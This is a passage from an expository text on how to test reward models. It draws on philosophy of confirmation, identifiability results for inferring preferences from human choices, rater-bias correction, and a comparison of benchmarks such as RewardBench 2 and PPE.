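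His example is a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man, as rumour has it. The king orders the jester to tell stories about his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The stories give the king no more reason to believe the rumour, however many he hears and even if they are all true. Developers do much the same if they use a reward model to correct the labels it disagrees with and then report how well it agrees with the corrected labels.

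Banning all such reasoning may demand too much. Titelbaum cites an argument by James Van Cleve that any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, the view that nobody is justified in believing much. If we had to confirm every source with another before relying on it, the checking would never end. Sober's condition doesn't require this. The evidence for the labels has to be independent of the two hypotheses about the reward model, but the people who gather it can rely on their eyesight, arithmetic and anything else not in dispute.

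### Using one part of a theory to test another

In 1980, the philosopher Clark Glymour defended a procedure he called "bootstrapping" to explain how observations of one kind of thing, such as points of light in the sky, can support claims about another, such as the orbits of planets. Rosenkrantz's *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian* describes how scientists, in Glymour's account, use part of a theory to work out from the observations whether a hypothesis holds in a particular case. They may even use the hypothesis itself, but some possible observations must lead, by the same reasoning, to a counterexample to it.

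Rosenkrantz illustrates this with a hypothesis that both Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomers accepted, that planets farther from the centre of their motion take longer to go round. Seen from the earth, Venus gets farther from the sun than Mercury does, so in Copernicus's sun-centred theory Venus must have the larger orbit. The hypothesis then implies that Venus takes longer to go round the sun, and so longer to return to the same alignment with the sun and the earth. Astronomers can time this return directly, and it takes about 584 days for Venus and 116 for Mercury. If Mercury had taken longer than Venus, the same reasoning would have refuted the hypothesis.

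In Ptolemy's earth-centred theory, astronomers could not work out the relative sizes of the orbits from observations. They assumed the hypothesis to decide which planet was farther away, so their observations could not count against it. The hypothesis was therefore testable with the help of the other theory but not with Ptolemy's.

Rosenkrantz thinks all this fits into the Bayesian approach. On his reading, a result supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis and the background theory together make the result certain, while the background theory alone does not. Glymour still considered Bayesian methods too permissive. His account covered only whether evidence supports a hypothesis. *Bootstrap confirmation made quantitative* (Douven and Meijs, 2006) extended it to cover how much.

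In *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing*, Glymour accepts that his original formal definition is untenable because of David Christensen's counterexamples, and asks whether the definition or the underlying idea was at fault. The requirement that a test be able to count against the hypothesis doesn't depend on the details of that definition, and Titelbaum's diagnosis of the fuel gauge leads to nearly the same requirement. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) also argues against rejecting this whole type of reasoning, and holds that modest restrictions from an older debate in the philosophy of science are enough to block the argument from cases like Roxanne's.

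Developers of reward models can run a test of Glymour's kind on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts differences in reward into choice probabilities. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. The formula then gives a gap of about 1 point for each pair, so A should be about 2 points above C and people should prefer it about 88% of the time. The developers use the formula both to calculate the gaps and to make the prediction, but the test isn't circular, because people might choose A over C only 60% of the time, which would show that the formula is wrong for these answers.

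If the prediction comes true, the developers have evidence that a single score for each answer explains the choices. They don't yet know what that score measures, because raters who judged answers by length could produce the same pattern.

### What the test and the model share

Many checks are better than Roxanne's but worse than a dipstick in the tank. Suppose her car had two fuel gauges connected to the same float. Comparing them would reveal a stuck needle but not a stuck float. A check is independent with respect to a particular fault if that fault would not mislead the check in the same way, so a check can be independent with respect to one fault and not another.

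A useful first step is to list what the test shares with the reward model. In the table, "base network" means the pretrained language model from which developers build a reward model or an AI judge.

| Shared by test and model | Fault the test can miss | How testers could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model has memorised the labels | Use new pairs |
| Raters | The model has learned the raters' biases | Use other raters, or questions whose answers software can check |
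| Base network | The model and the AI judge have inherited the same misconception | Use people, or a judge built on a different network |
| Developer | The instructions to raters misdescribe the intended goal | Let outsiders choose the cases and the standard |

The weakest test repeats training pairs with their original labels. New pairs labelled by the same raters are better because they expose memorisation, but they don't reveal the raters' biases. If new raters label the new pairs, the test can also reveal biases peculiar to the first group. An AI judge from another company may still share the reward model's base network, and a judge built on a different network may follow the same developer's instructions. A program that checks the answers to maths problems typically shares no training pairs, raters, base network or instructions with the reward model, unless the developers also used it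 to label the training data.

Sources with separate origins can still share a fault. Two companies could hire different raters in different countries who all favour longer answers. If testers want to know whether a reward model ranks answers by length, a colleague whose judgements demonstrably ignore length would be more useful than an outsider who likes long answers. Testers can use the list of what the sources share to decide where to look for common faults, but they still have to check for the fault that the rival hypothesis describes.

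A test can be independent of a theory even when the theory also covers the measuring instruments. For example, a physicist can check a thermometer in melting ice without first deciding whether the latest theory of heat is right. *Testability and the Unity of Science* (2004) discusses the worry that a theory of everything could never be tested independently of itself, because it would make claims about the instruments too. This worry is more serious when one language model writes the questions, the answers and the verdicts, because a single misconception can then affect all three.

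Any check may share a hidden fault with the model, so several short, separate lines of evidence are usually better than one long one. Each assumption added to an argument lowers the chance that all of them hold. With five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, that chance is only 59%.

Agreement between separate tests gives stronger support when their errors are independent. Suppose three tests each have a 20% chance of giving the wrong verdict about a reward model, and the tester initially considers either verdict equally likely. If the errors are independent and all three tests agree, the chance that their verdict is wrong is 0.2³/(0.2³ + 0.8³), or about 1.5%. But suppose half of each test's 20% error rate comes from a shared cause that makes all three fail together, such as a bias common to all the raters. The chance that an agreed verdict is wrong is then about 14%, not much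 better than the 20% for a single test.

### Does the assumption have to be true?

The worked examples so far have mostly treated an auxiliary assumption as either true or false. Dethier regards such assumptions as tools, and he supports this view with two cases in which scientists used an assumption they knew to be false.

One of his cases is the dispute between Newton and Huygens over whether gravity is universal. Their theories implied different shapes for the spinning earth, and so disagreed about how the strength of gravity varies with latitude. To measure that strength, experimenters looked for the length of string at which a pendulum takes one second to swing each way. They converted the length *l* and the period *T* (two seconds, there and back) into an acceleration with the formula a = 4π²l/T².

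This formula is false because it ignores how widely the pendulum swings. If the pendulum swings 5° to each side, the true period is only about 0.05% longer than the formula implies, but at 60° the difference is about 7%. So Huygens told his experimenters to keep the swings small. Errors kept the early measurements from settling the dispute, but Dethier argues that a false formula was good enough for the purpose.

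In his other case, the assumption is false *because* the hypothesis is true. Biologists sometimes suspect that individuals with two different versions of a gene have an advantage over those with two copies of the same version. The Hardy-Weinberg model predicts that if the two versions have frequencies *p* and *q*, a share 2pq of the next generation will carry both. The model assumes an infinite population and no natural selection. If the suspicion is right, there is selection, but biologists can still use the model as a control to predict what would happen without it. They take a lasting excess over 2pq as evidence for the advantage.

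A rule that ranks answers by word count can serve the same purpose for reward models, even if nobody believes that a model follows it. The rule would score 90% on the lopsided pairs above, so a tester should not be impressed by a reward model that scores 91%.

Imperfect labels can be good enough in the same way. Suppose 10% of the labels in the balanced set are wrong at random. The tracking hypothesis then predicts 86% agreement instead of 95%, and the length hypothesis still predicts 50%. If the model agrees with 17 of the 20 labels, the result still favours the tracking hypothesis by about 220 to 1, even though the assumption that the labels are correct is false.

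The kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Dethier discusses a formula in which a broken thermometer's reading carries no information, so people should fall back on what they believed before. He adds that this is an idealisation, because it matters how an instrument is broken. Random labelling errors weaken the evidence, but labels that follow length can reverse it, as the 19 agreements showed.

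Showing that an assumption is reliable for a particular task also takes less evidence than showing that it is true. In Dethier's example, his experience near home is good evidence that the next swan he sees will be white, but not that all swans are white. Testers who use labels only for short factual questions likewise need evidence about such questions, not a theory of human judgement. They can test the same raters on similar questions with known answers, or check whether the result changes with labels from another source. Sometimes neither is possible, and they can only assess several assumptions together.

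Some philosophers argue that swapping one assumption for another adds no support for a conclusion when every version of the assumption is known to be false. This objection is much weaker if assumptions only need to be reliable, not true. In that case, we can check three imperfect sets of labels with different faults against one another.

Sober's requirement still applies, because evidence that a tool is reliable also needs independent support. Dethier points out that a thermometer that always reads 20 °F too high is still useful to anyone who knows about the error and subtracts it. Testers can likewise correct for raters' preference for long answers, provided they have measured it on questions with known answers. If they instead estimate it from how far the labels differ from the reward model's own scores, they repeat Roxanne's mistake by assuming that the scores they are testing are accurate.

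## What human choices cannot separate

Reward models learn from people's choices, and testers mostly check them against people's choices too. More choices reduce random error, but some questions would stay open even if people compared every pair of answers any number of times. A quantity is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine it uniquely. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so absolute scores aren't identifiable under it. This is harmless because the differences are enough to rank the answers to a prompt, but other ambiguities can reverse the ranking.

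Human choices cannot separate some goals because people can do the same thing for different reasons. Skalse and Abate (2024) discuss this problem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns the field that tries to infer people's goals from their actions. To do this, researchers need a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how goals lead to actions, such as the Bradley-Terry formula.

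### Three explanations for the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could infer the goal and the behavioural model together. They describe a person as a reward *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

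Imagine a rater who always chooses the polite answer over the rude one. At least three combinations produce this behaviour:

- *A rational planner with R.* The rater values politeness and chooses what they value.
- *An anti-rational planner with −R.* The rater values rudeness and always chooses the answer they value less.
- *A planner that ignores reward.* The rater picks polite answers by a fixed rule, whatever they value.

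A planner that ignores reward is compatible with any reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule any out. Watching the rater in new situations would not help, because all three explanations already cover every situation. An AI system acting on this evidence would also have no safe option. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst-case loss.

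Scientists usually discard contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would work here. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and argued as follows:

1. Anyone who has a program for the planner and the reward can get the behaviour by adding one short step, which applies the planner to the reward. No combination can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
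2. Anyone who has a program for the behaviour can get the planner that ignores reward by adding the instruction "do this whatever the reward". That combination is therefore about as simple as any can be.
3. Anyone who has the right combination can get the anti-rational one by adding two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.

Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that it would favour the wrong explanations, because the right one has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of those people would have to include such details. The results hold for any programming language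 that can express the added steps briefly, but not for every language, since someone could invent one in which the right combination is a single symbol.

### How far modest assumptions go

An obvious reply is that nobody believes people systematically choose what they hate, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't dispute this. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared assumptions that people didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, plus enough data, would be sufficient.

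Developers can rule out both the anti-rational planner and the planner that ignores reward by assuming that people are more likely to choose what they value more. The Bradley-Terry formula already contains this assumption, and developers can defend it without trusting any particular reward model, so the most bizarre explanations are not a practical worry. But developers still can't tell from this assumption which choices are mistakes. If a rater prefers a confident answer that contains an error, they may value confidence more than accuracy, or they may have missed the error.

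Human choices can sometimes help to select a behavioural model, if the candidate models predict different choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two accounts of how people judge short clips of behaviour. The usual account is that people add up the rewards within each clip. The alternative is that they judge how far the behaviour departs from the best possible decisions, a quantity called regret. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Adding up rewards favours the first car, because it hasn't hit anything yet, while regret favours the second.

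Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed rewards did in a simple driving-style grid world. They also proved that unlimited choices based on regret would identify a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one, whereas choices based on summed rewards may not, for example when every clip contains a single step. Whether the reward can be identified therefore depends partly on what people consider when they choose. But some ordinary accounts of how people choose predict exactly the same choices, so how well they fit those choices cannot show which is right.

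### When raters miss the difference

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses one such case. The model describes a choice by its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing answer 1 divided by the chance of choosing answer 2. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, 1 means about 73%, and −1 about 27%. In Xing's model,

log-odds = default + attention × (true value of answer 1 − true value of answer 2)

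The true value is what a rater would assign after taking in all the relevant information and applying the intended standard. Attention is zero or positive and can differ from pair to pair. The default covers influences that don't grow with the difference in value, such as a habit of choosing the answer shown first or the one in a familiar format. If the default is always 0 and attention is always 1, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

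The model draws on rational inattention, a theory from economics in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of finding out more. Attention is then 1 divided by the effort needed to get information. A rater can see at a glance that one answer is gibberish, but may need an hour to find a false step in a long argument.

A near-even split can therefore have two causes. If two summaries are equally good, the difference in value is 0 and half the raters choose each. But suppose one summary contains a serious but subtle falsehood, and the difference is 4. With attention of 1, about 98% of raters would choose the accurate summary. With attention of 0.01, the log-odds of choosing it are only 0.04, and about 51% would. A reward model trained on the low-attention votes would give the two summaries almost the same score.

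Repeating the comparison helps very slowly. By one of Xing's lower bounds, developers would need at least 1,600 votes to identify the better summary with at most a 10% chance of error. If attention were ten times higher, the bound would fall to 17. Both figures assume that the default is zero and that developers know how much attention the raters paid.

In practice they usually know neither. Suppose 73% of raters choose answer 1, so that the log-odds are 1. All of the following explanations fit:

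| Default | Attention | True difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |

The last row implies that most raters chose the worse answer, perhaps because its format was familiar. Xing proves that developers can construct such an explanation for *any* set of true values and any levels of attention, by setting the default for each pair to whatever the values and attention leave unexplained. Developers cannot tell these explanations apart by collecting more votes of the same kind or using a larger neural network, and a Bayesian who favours one of them must do so on other grounds. Even if attention cannot be negative, unrestricted defaults leave the rewards as undetermined as Armstrong and Mindermann's planners did.

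If developers know that the defaults are zero, they can infer that the answer chosen more often is better, but not by how much. They can measure and correct for a habit of choosing the first answer by swapping the order of the answers. A preference for a familiar format is harder to remove because the format stays with the answer when the order changes.

### Every majority right, the ranking wrong

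A reward model can learn the wrong ranking even when most raters choose the better answer in every pair. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and raters notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other two differences. The table shows a version in which the log-odds of choosing the better answer are 2 for B and C and 0.4 for each of the other pairs. It also shows the choices predicted by the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores when all three pairs are equally common.

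| Pair | True difference | Attention | Raters choosing the better answer | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first even though A is better and 60% of raters prefer it to B. Each answer can have only one score, and B's is higher than A's because B beat C overwhelmingly while A beat C only narrowly. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

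In this case, developers could detect the problem from the votes alone by testing whether they fit the Bradley-Terry formula, under which two 73% preferences implied a third of 88% in the earlier example. If the formula held, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A would sum to zero, because each score would be added once and subtracted once. Here they sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Passing this test would not show what the scores measure. If raters gave every concise answer a bonus, the sum would still be zero, and the bonus would become part of the fitted reward.

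Xing applied a test of this kind to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data contained 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The circular part of the log-odds, which no set of scores can reproduce, made up about 4.2% of their total squared size. Chance alone produces some circularity, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The circular share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

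These votes therefore don't fit a single score per model, but the misfit is small and may not come from inattention. Combining votes from many people on many prompts, as these data do, can also produce circular results. The excess of circular results is also less clear when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for ruling out chance).

For more direct evidence that attention varies, Xing turned to an experiment by Tavares and colleagues. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The researchers set the angles, so they could measure the true difference, and they recorded response times and eye movements. Each step of difference changed the log-odds by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70, six times as much, for the most sensitive. With no default, a one-step difference would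 lead the first to choose correctly about 61% of the time and the second about 94%.

When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, their log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, nearly the increase associated with a one-step improvement in the bar itself. This resembles a default, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it. Judging angles is also much simpler than judging essays. The experiment makes it plausible that raters differ in sensitivity, but it doesn't show how much they differ in preference data for language models.

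### When the assumed model of people is slightly wrong

No behavioural model of people will be perfect, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question for rewards inferred from demonstrations, such as a person steering a simulated spacecraft. They found that small model errors can cause large reward errors in the worst case, but cause only small ones under certain conditions.

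In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the behavioural model can push the squared error in the reward above half its maximum possible value. The proof covers actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to fire a thruster. It uses an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, except in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. The intervals are so narrow that they barely affect overall behaviour, but they completely change how well each reward explains the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since a real person's biases would not line up so precisely with the recorded actions.

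For the encouraging result, they assume that exactly one reward fits the data best and that behaviour responds to the reward in a regular way, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making chocolate more rewarding should never cause someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Under these assumptions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the behavioural model

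The error in the behavioural model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The number *c* measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. Halving the error in the behavioural model halves the bound.

In their simulations, small errors in the behavioural model did lead to small errors in the reward, including when the simulated people were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events. The researchers also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward improved as the researchers moved their behavioural model from near-perfect play towards how these people played. However, the only unknown in that reward was the position of the landing pad, which is far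 simpler than what makes an answer good.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to both of Hong and colleagues' assumptions and to their measure of error. In most real problems, several rewards fit the data equally well. The distance between the numbers in two rewards can also be misleading. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing any preferences. Values of 0.01 and −0.01 for honesty are close together but favour opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

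With this measure, they prove that no behavioural model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee an accurate result if people depart from the model even slightly. This includes the most common models of noisy choice. For example, someone who barely prefers A to B might choose A 50.1% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference might choose it 49.9% of the time. They behave almost identically even though their rankings are reversed. A slightly wrong *discount rate* (how much less people value rewards that come later) can also lead to a nearly unrelated reward. This matters when people act over many steps, but not for a reward model that scores a complete answer at once.

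In the common models of noisy choice, being wrong about how randomly people choose is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate also show that, in these models, the error stays within a chosen limit exactly when people behave as the assumed model would predict for *some* reward within that limit of the true one. For example, raters who add a small, fixed bonus to long answers behave like Bradley-Terry raters with a slightly different goal, so the error is no larger than the effect of the bonus. Developers could also remove the worst cases by ruling out some rewards in advance, but only if they have grounds to believe that the true reward isn't one of those they exclude.

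The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues bound the average error for one true reward, while Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers all possible rewards. Hong and colleagues' bound weakens when choices hardly depend on the reward. For a single comparison in Xing's model, *c* is at most a quarter of attention squared, so the factor 2/*c* is at least 8 when attention is 1 and at least 800 when it is 0.1. The bound is therefore weakest for subtle faults that raters rarely notice.

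### Biases that all raters share

When raters have different biases, their votes disagree in ways that developers can learn from. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) worked out in *BA-DPO* how much developers can learn from this disagreement. Their model assumes that each rater adds a personal bonus or penalty to every answer with a certain feature, such as being long, and that developers know which answers have the feature and which rater cast each vote.

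Suppose two raters compare a long answer with a short one. Rater 1 chooses the long answer 88% of the time and rater 2 chooses it 73% of the time, so their log-odds are 2 and 1. Here are three explanations:

| Real advantage of the long answer | Rater 1's bias towards length | Rater 2's bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 |

Rater 1's bias is always 1 greater than rater 2's, so the votes determine the difference between their biases. The average bias remains unknown because a larger real advantage for long answers would offset an equal reduction in both biases. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of raters, as long as a chain of shared comparisons links them all.

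A reward model receives the question and the answer but not the rater's identity. If it learns from equal numbers of votes by these two raters, it can reproduce their average behaviour by giving the long answer an advantage of about 1.4, but it cannot score the same answer higher for rater 1 than for rater 2. Differences between the raters remain visible as disagreement, but a bias they share can become part of the reward without producing any disagreement.

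Ferrara and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They signed the answers with first names that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 raters who on average favoured certain names. The probability that a small policy signed with a woman's name was about 0.5 before training, 0.96 after ordinary DPO, and about 0.55 when the researchers added parameters for the raters' bias. Across two policies and both kinds of names, this correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift. A method that gives more weight to poorly served groups of raters removed only 4% to 18%, because a bias shared by every group doesn't show up as disagreement between them.

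The estimated biases of individual raters correlated closely with the planted ones (0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race). This is consistent with the proof, because a correlation ignores the average level. But the researchers could not have determined from the votes whether the average preference for certain names was a bias or a sign of quality. They chose to treat it as a bias by starting the bias parameters at zero and keeping the starting policy's rate of each name as the standard.

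Few people would object to this for names. Length is harder, because a longer answer is sometimes better. On votes from 227 real raters, ordinary DPO increased the small policy's average answer from 289 to 384 word pieces, and the correction removed about half of the increase. Nobody can tell from these votes whether half was the right amount. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of standard a normative decision, and suggest that judgements from raters known to be unbiased could set the average instead. In the table above, knowing that rater 2 has no bias towards length would rule out every row except the middle one. Evidence that rater 2 is unbiased would have to come from outside these votes, for example from questions with known answers.

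### What other kinds of data can add

Response times contain information that choices lack. In the experiment with the tilted bars, participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference between them was largest. Xing calculated that a single choice provided only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.035 bits for a response time. (Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question provides 1 bit if both answers are equally likely.) One response time still provides very little information, but developers could combine many, and annotation platforms typically record them already.

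To use response times, developers must assume a relationship between time and the size of the difference. The researchers could measure this relationship for the bars because they had set the angles. When people compare essays, a slow choice might mean that the essays are equally good or that one has a flaw that takes a long time to find. A quick choice might mean that the difference is obvious or that the rater only skimmed. Developers would need to measure response times on pairs whose true difference they know, and then assume that people behave the same way on other pairs. Without this, the times show that more information is available but don't identify the reward.

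Ratings of single answers can also supply information that comparisons leave out. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study reward models that give each answer an average value and a *spread*, which describes how much judgements of it vary. They assume that the judgements follow a bell curve. Comparisons can't identify both quantities, because the predicted choices stay the same if you double every average and every spread, or add a constant to every average.

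Their solution is to rate each answer against two fixed thresholds, or *anchors*, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". Call the thresholds t₁ and t₂. From the share of judgements above each threshold, a table of the bell curve gives the distances z₁ and z₂, measured in spreads, by which the average lies above the thresholds. Then

spread = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

average = t₁ + spread × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the upper one, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so its average and spread are both about 2. If 98% put another answer above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the upper one, its average is also about 2, but its spread is only about 1. One threshold would give only one equation for the two unknowns, the average and the spread.

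The method assumes that the thresholds mean the same thing for every answer and that the same underlying judgement produces both the ratings and the comparisons. The second assumption would fail if raters read single answers carefully but skimmed when comparing two. The anchors also do not remove a bias that all raters share. If everyone overrates long answers, more long answers will pass both thresholds, and the calculation, though correct, will give an average that is too high.

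Existing preference data often lack such ratings, so Fang and colleagues generated them from the scores of other reward models or from language models acting as judges. This saves the cost of human raters, but developers must also check whether those models share the biases of the reward model they are training.

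## Agreement with labels, benchmarks and other judges

Developers usually judge a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a public set of prompts and answers with labels. Wrong labels can raise or lower the score, as the formula for label error showed, so it matters who or what produced the labels and whether anyone checked them.

### Where the labels come from

*RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model earns a point if it gives the right answer the highest score. Guessing would earn 25%, compared with 50% on pairs, so scores look worse than accuracy on pairs. A model that scored the right answer above each wrong one 92% of the time, independently, would earn 78%.

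*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena. The second contains 2,555 prompts from existing tests of maths, coding, science, general knowledge and instruction-following, whose answers a program can check. For each prompt, a single language model wrote 32 answers, so the right and wrong answers come from the same model and the mistakes are ones it makes naturally.

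| Part of the benchmark | What decides which answer is right | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | A program | People read every item |
| RewardBench 2, maths | The most common answer among several language models | People checked every item |
| RewardBench 2, safety | GPT-4o, following written rules | People checked every item |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | GPT-4o and Claude, which must agree | Spot checks |
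| RewardBench 2, focus | The instructions that produced the answers | People checked the method but not every item |
| PPE, correctness | A program | Not needed for most items |
| PPE, votes | The person who asked the question | None |

Labels that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids the letter "u", have the best independent support. The factuality labels have weaker support. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which Claude and GPT-4o disagreed, but a misconception that both models share would pass this filter. In the voting part of PPE, each pair has a single vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. That vote is good evidence of what this person chose, but it can't show how often two people would agree, so the highest score a perfect model could reach is unknown.

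A third benchmark, RM-Bench, has 1,327 prompts. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), 757 of them are maths and coding problems with automatic checks. For another 129, the bad answer is a good answer with factual errors inserted. Frick and colleagues object to forced errors like these because they may not resemble the errors a policy makes. *RewardBench 2* offers some support for the objection, since its factuality questions were hardest for reward models when all the wrong answers were natural mistakes.

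### What the scores say about the models

The highest RewardBench 2 score in the table below comes from *Skill-RM* (2026), which uses a general language model as the judge and compares it with earlier reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

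Each benchmark has a different winner. The 0.9-point lead on RewardBench 2 means little because some domains have so few prompts that the standard error of an average score is about 1 point.

The averages also hide large differences between domains. The Skywork model scored 98.4% on focus and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on maths and 66.3% on precise instructions. Label errors are unlikely to explain the low score on precise instructions, because a program checked those labels and people reviewed them. The focus score is less impressive than it looks, because the wrong answers in that domain were responses to altered prompts and may be easy to spot.

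On PPE in 2024, the best reward model picked the right answer in 69% of the pairs with checkable answers. Frick and colleagues also included a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that ranks longer answers higher. It scored 46% overall and 31% on coding, so a model that scores 69% can't be ranking by length alone.

A reward model may also score well because its training data overlapped with the benchmark. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of Skywork's earlier reward model removed 4,957 training pairs because they overlapped with prompts in the first RewardBench. RewardBench 2 avoided this problem when it came out in 2025 by using new prompts, but developers have had access to those prompts since. PPE's votes are easier to replace, because Chatbot Arena keeps collecting new ones.

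Several benchmarks cover narrower ground. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on legal questions, and *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether they cope with diverse preferences. *UXBench Pro* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for mainly measuring correctness or usefulness for training, rather than whether a reward model captures what different users want. A program can confirm that an answer is correct, but not that it has the qualities different users want.

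### Measuring something nobody can observe directly

Psychologists faced this problem long before reward models existed, when they wanted to measure attributes such as intelligence and anxiety, which no single observation defines. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such attributes *constructs*. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. To support that claim, researchers predict what the scores should correlate with, what should change them and what should not, and then test those predictions.

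In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod* design, which can organise part of this work. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. If different methods agree on the same trait, the measurements have *convergent validity*. They also need *discriminant validity*, meaning a measure of one trait shouldn't agree just as well with measures of another. Without it, the scores may reflect the method more than the trait.

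Suppose experts rate 500 answers for helpfulness and correctness, and a reward model scores each answer separately on both. ArmoRM, a real reward model, predicts 19 separate attributes. The invented numbers below are correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| | Experts, helpfulness | Experts, correctness | Model, helpfulness |
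|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, correctness | 0.40 | | |
| Model, helpfulness | 0.60 | 0.35 | |
| Model, correctness | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

A developer who checked only helpfulness would see a respectable correlation with the experts' ratings (0.60) and miss the problems in the rest of the table. The model's correctness score correlates better with the experts' helpfulness ratings (0.55) than with their correctness ratings (0.35). Its two scores are also nearly the same (0.90), although the experts treat the two qualities as fairly distinct (0.40). Both scores probably reflect the same general quality of each answer.

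The correlation of 0.35 could partly reflect unreliable expert ratings. If two experts' correctness ratings correlate at only 0.49, and their errors are independent, even a model that scored correctness perfectly could reach a correlation of only 0.70 (the square root of 0.49) with a single expert's ratings. But unreliable ratings wouldn't explain why the model's correctness score follows the experts' helpfulness ratings.

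Published benchmarks rarely come with a full table of this kind, but parts of one are available. *RewardBench 2* compares the scores of 17 reward models on five benchmarks and finds correlations between 0.89 and 0.98. Part of this apparent convergent validity comes from three models that the researchers made deliberately bad by reversing preference labels in training. Any sensible benchmark would put those three at the bottom. Leaving them out and recalculating from the published scores lowers RewardBench 2's correlation with RM-Bench from 0.96 to 0.78, and its correlation with PPE's human votes from 0.89 to 0.46. The remaining 14 models all score between 59.5% and 63.5% on the votes, and this narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, the benchmarks agree much more about which models are very bad than about which are best.

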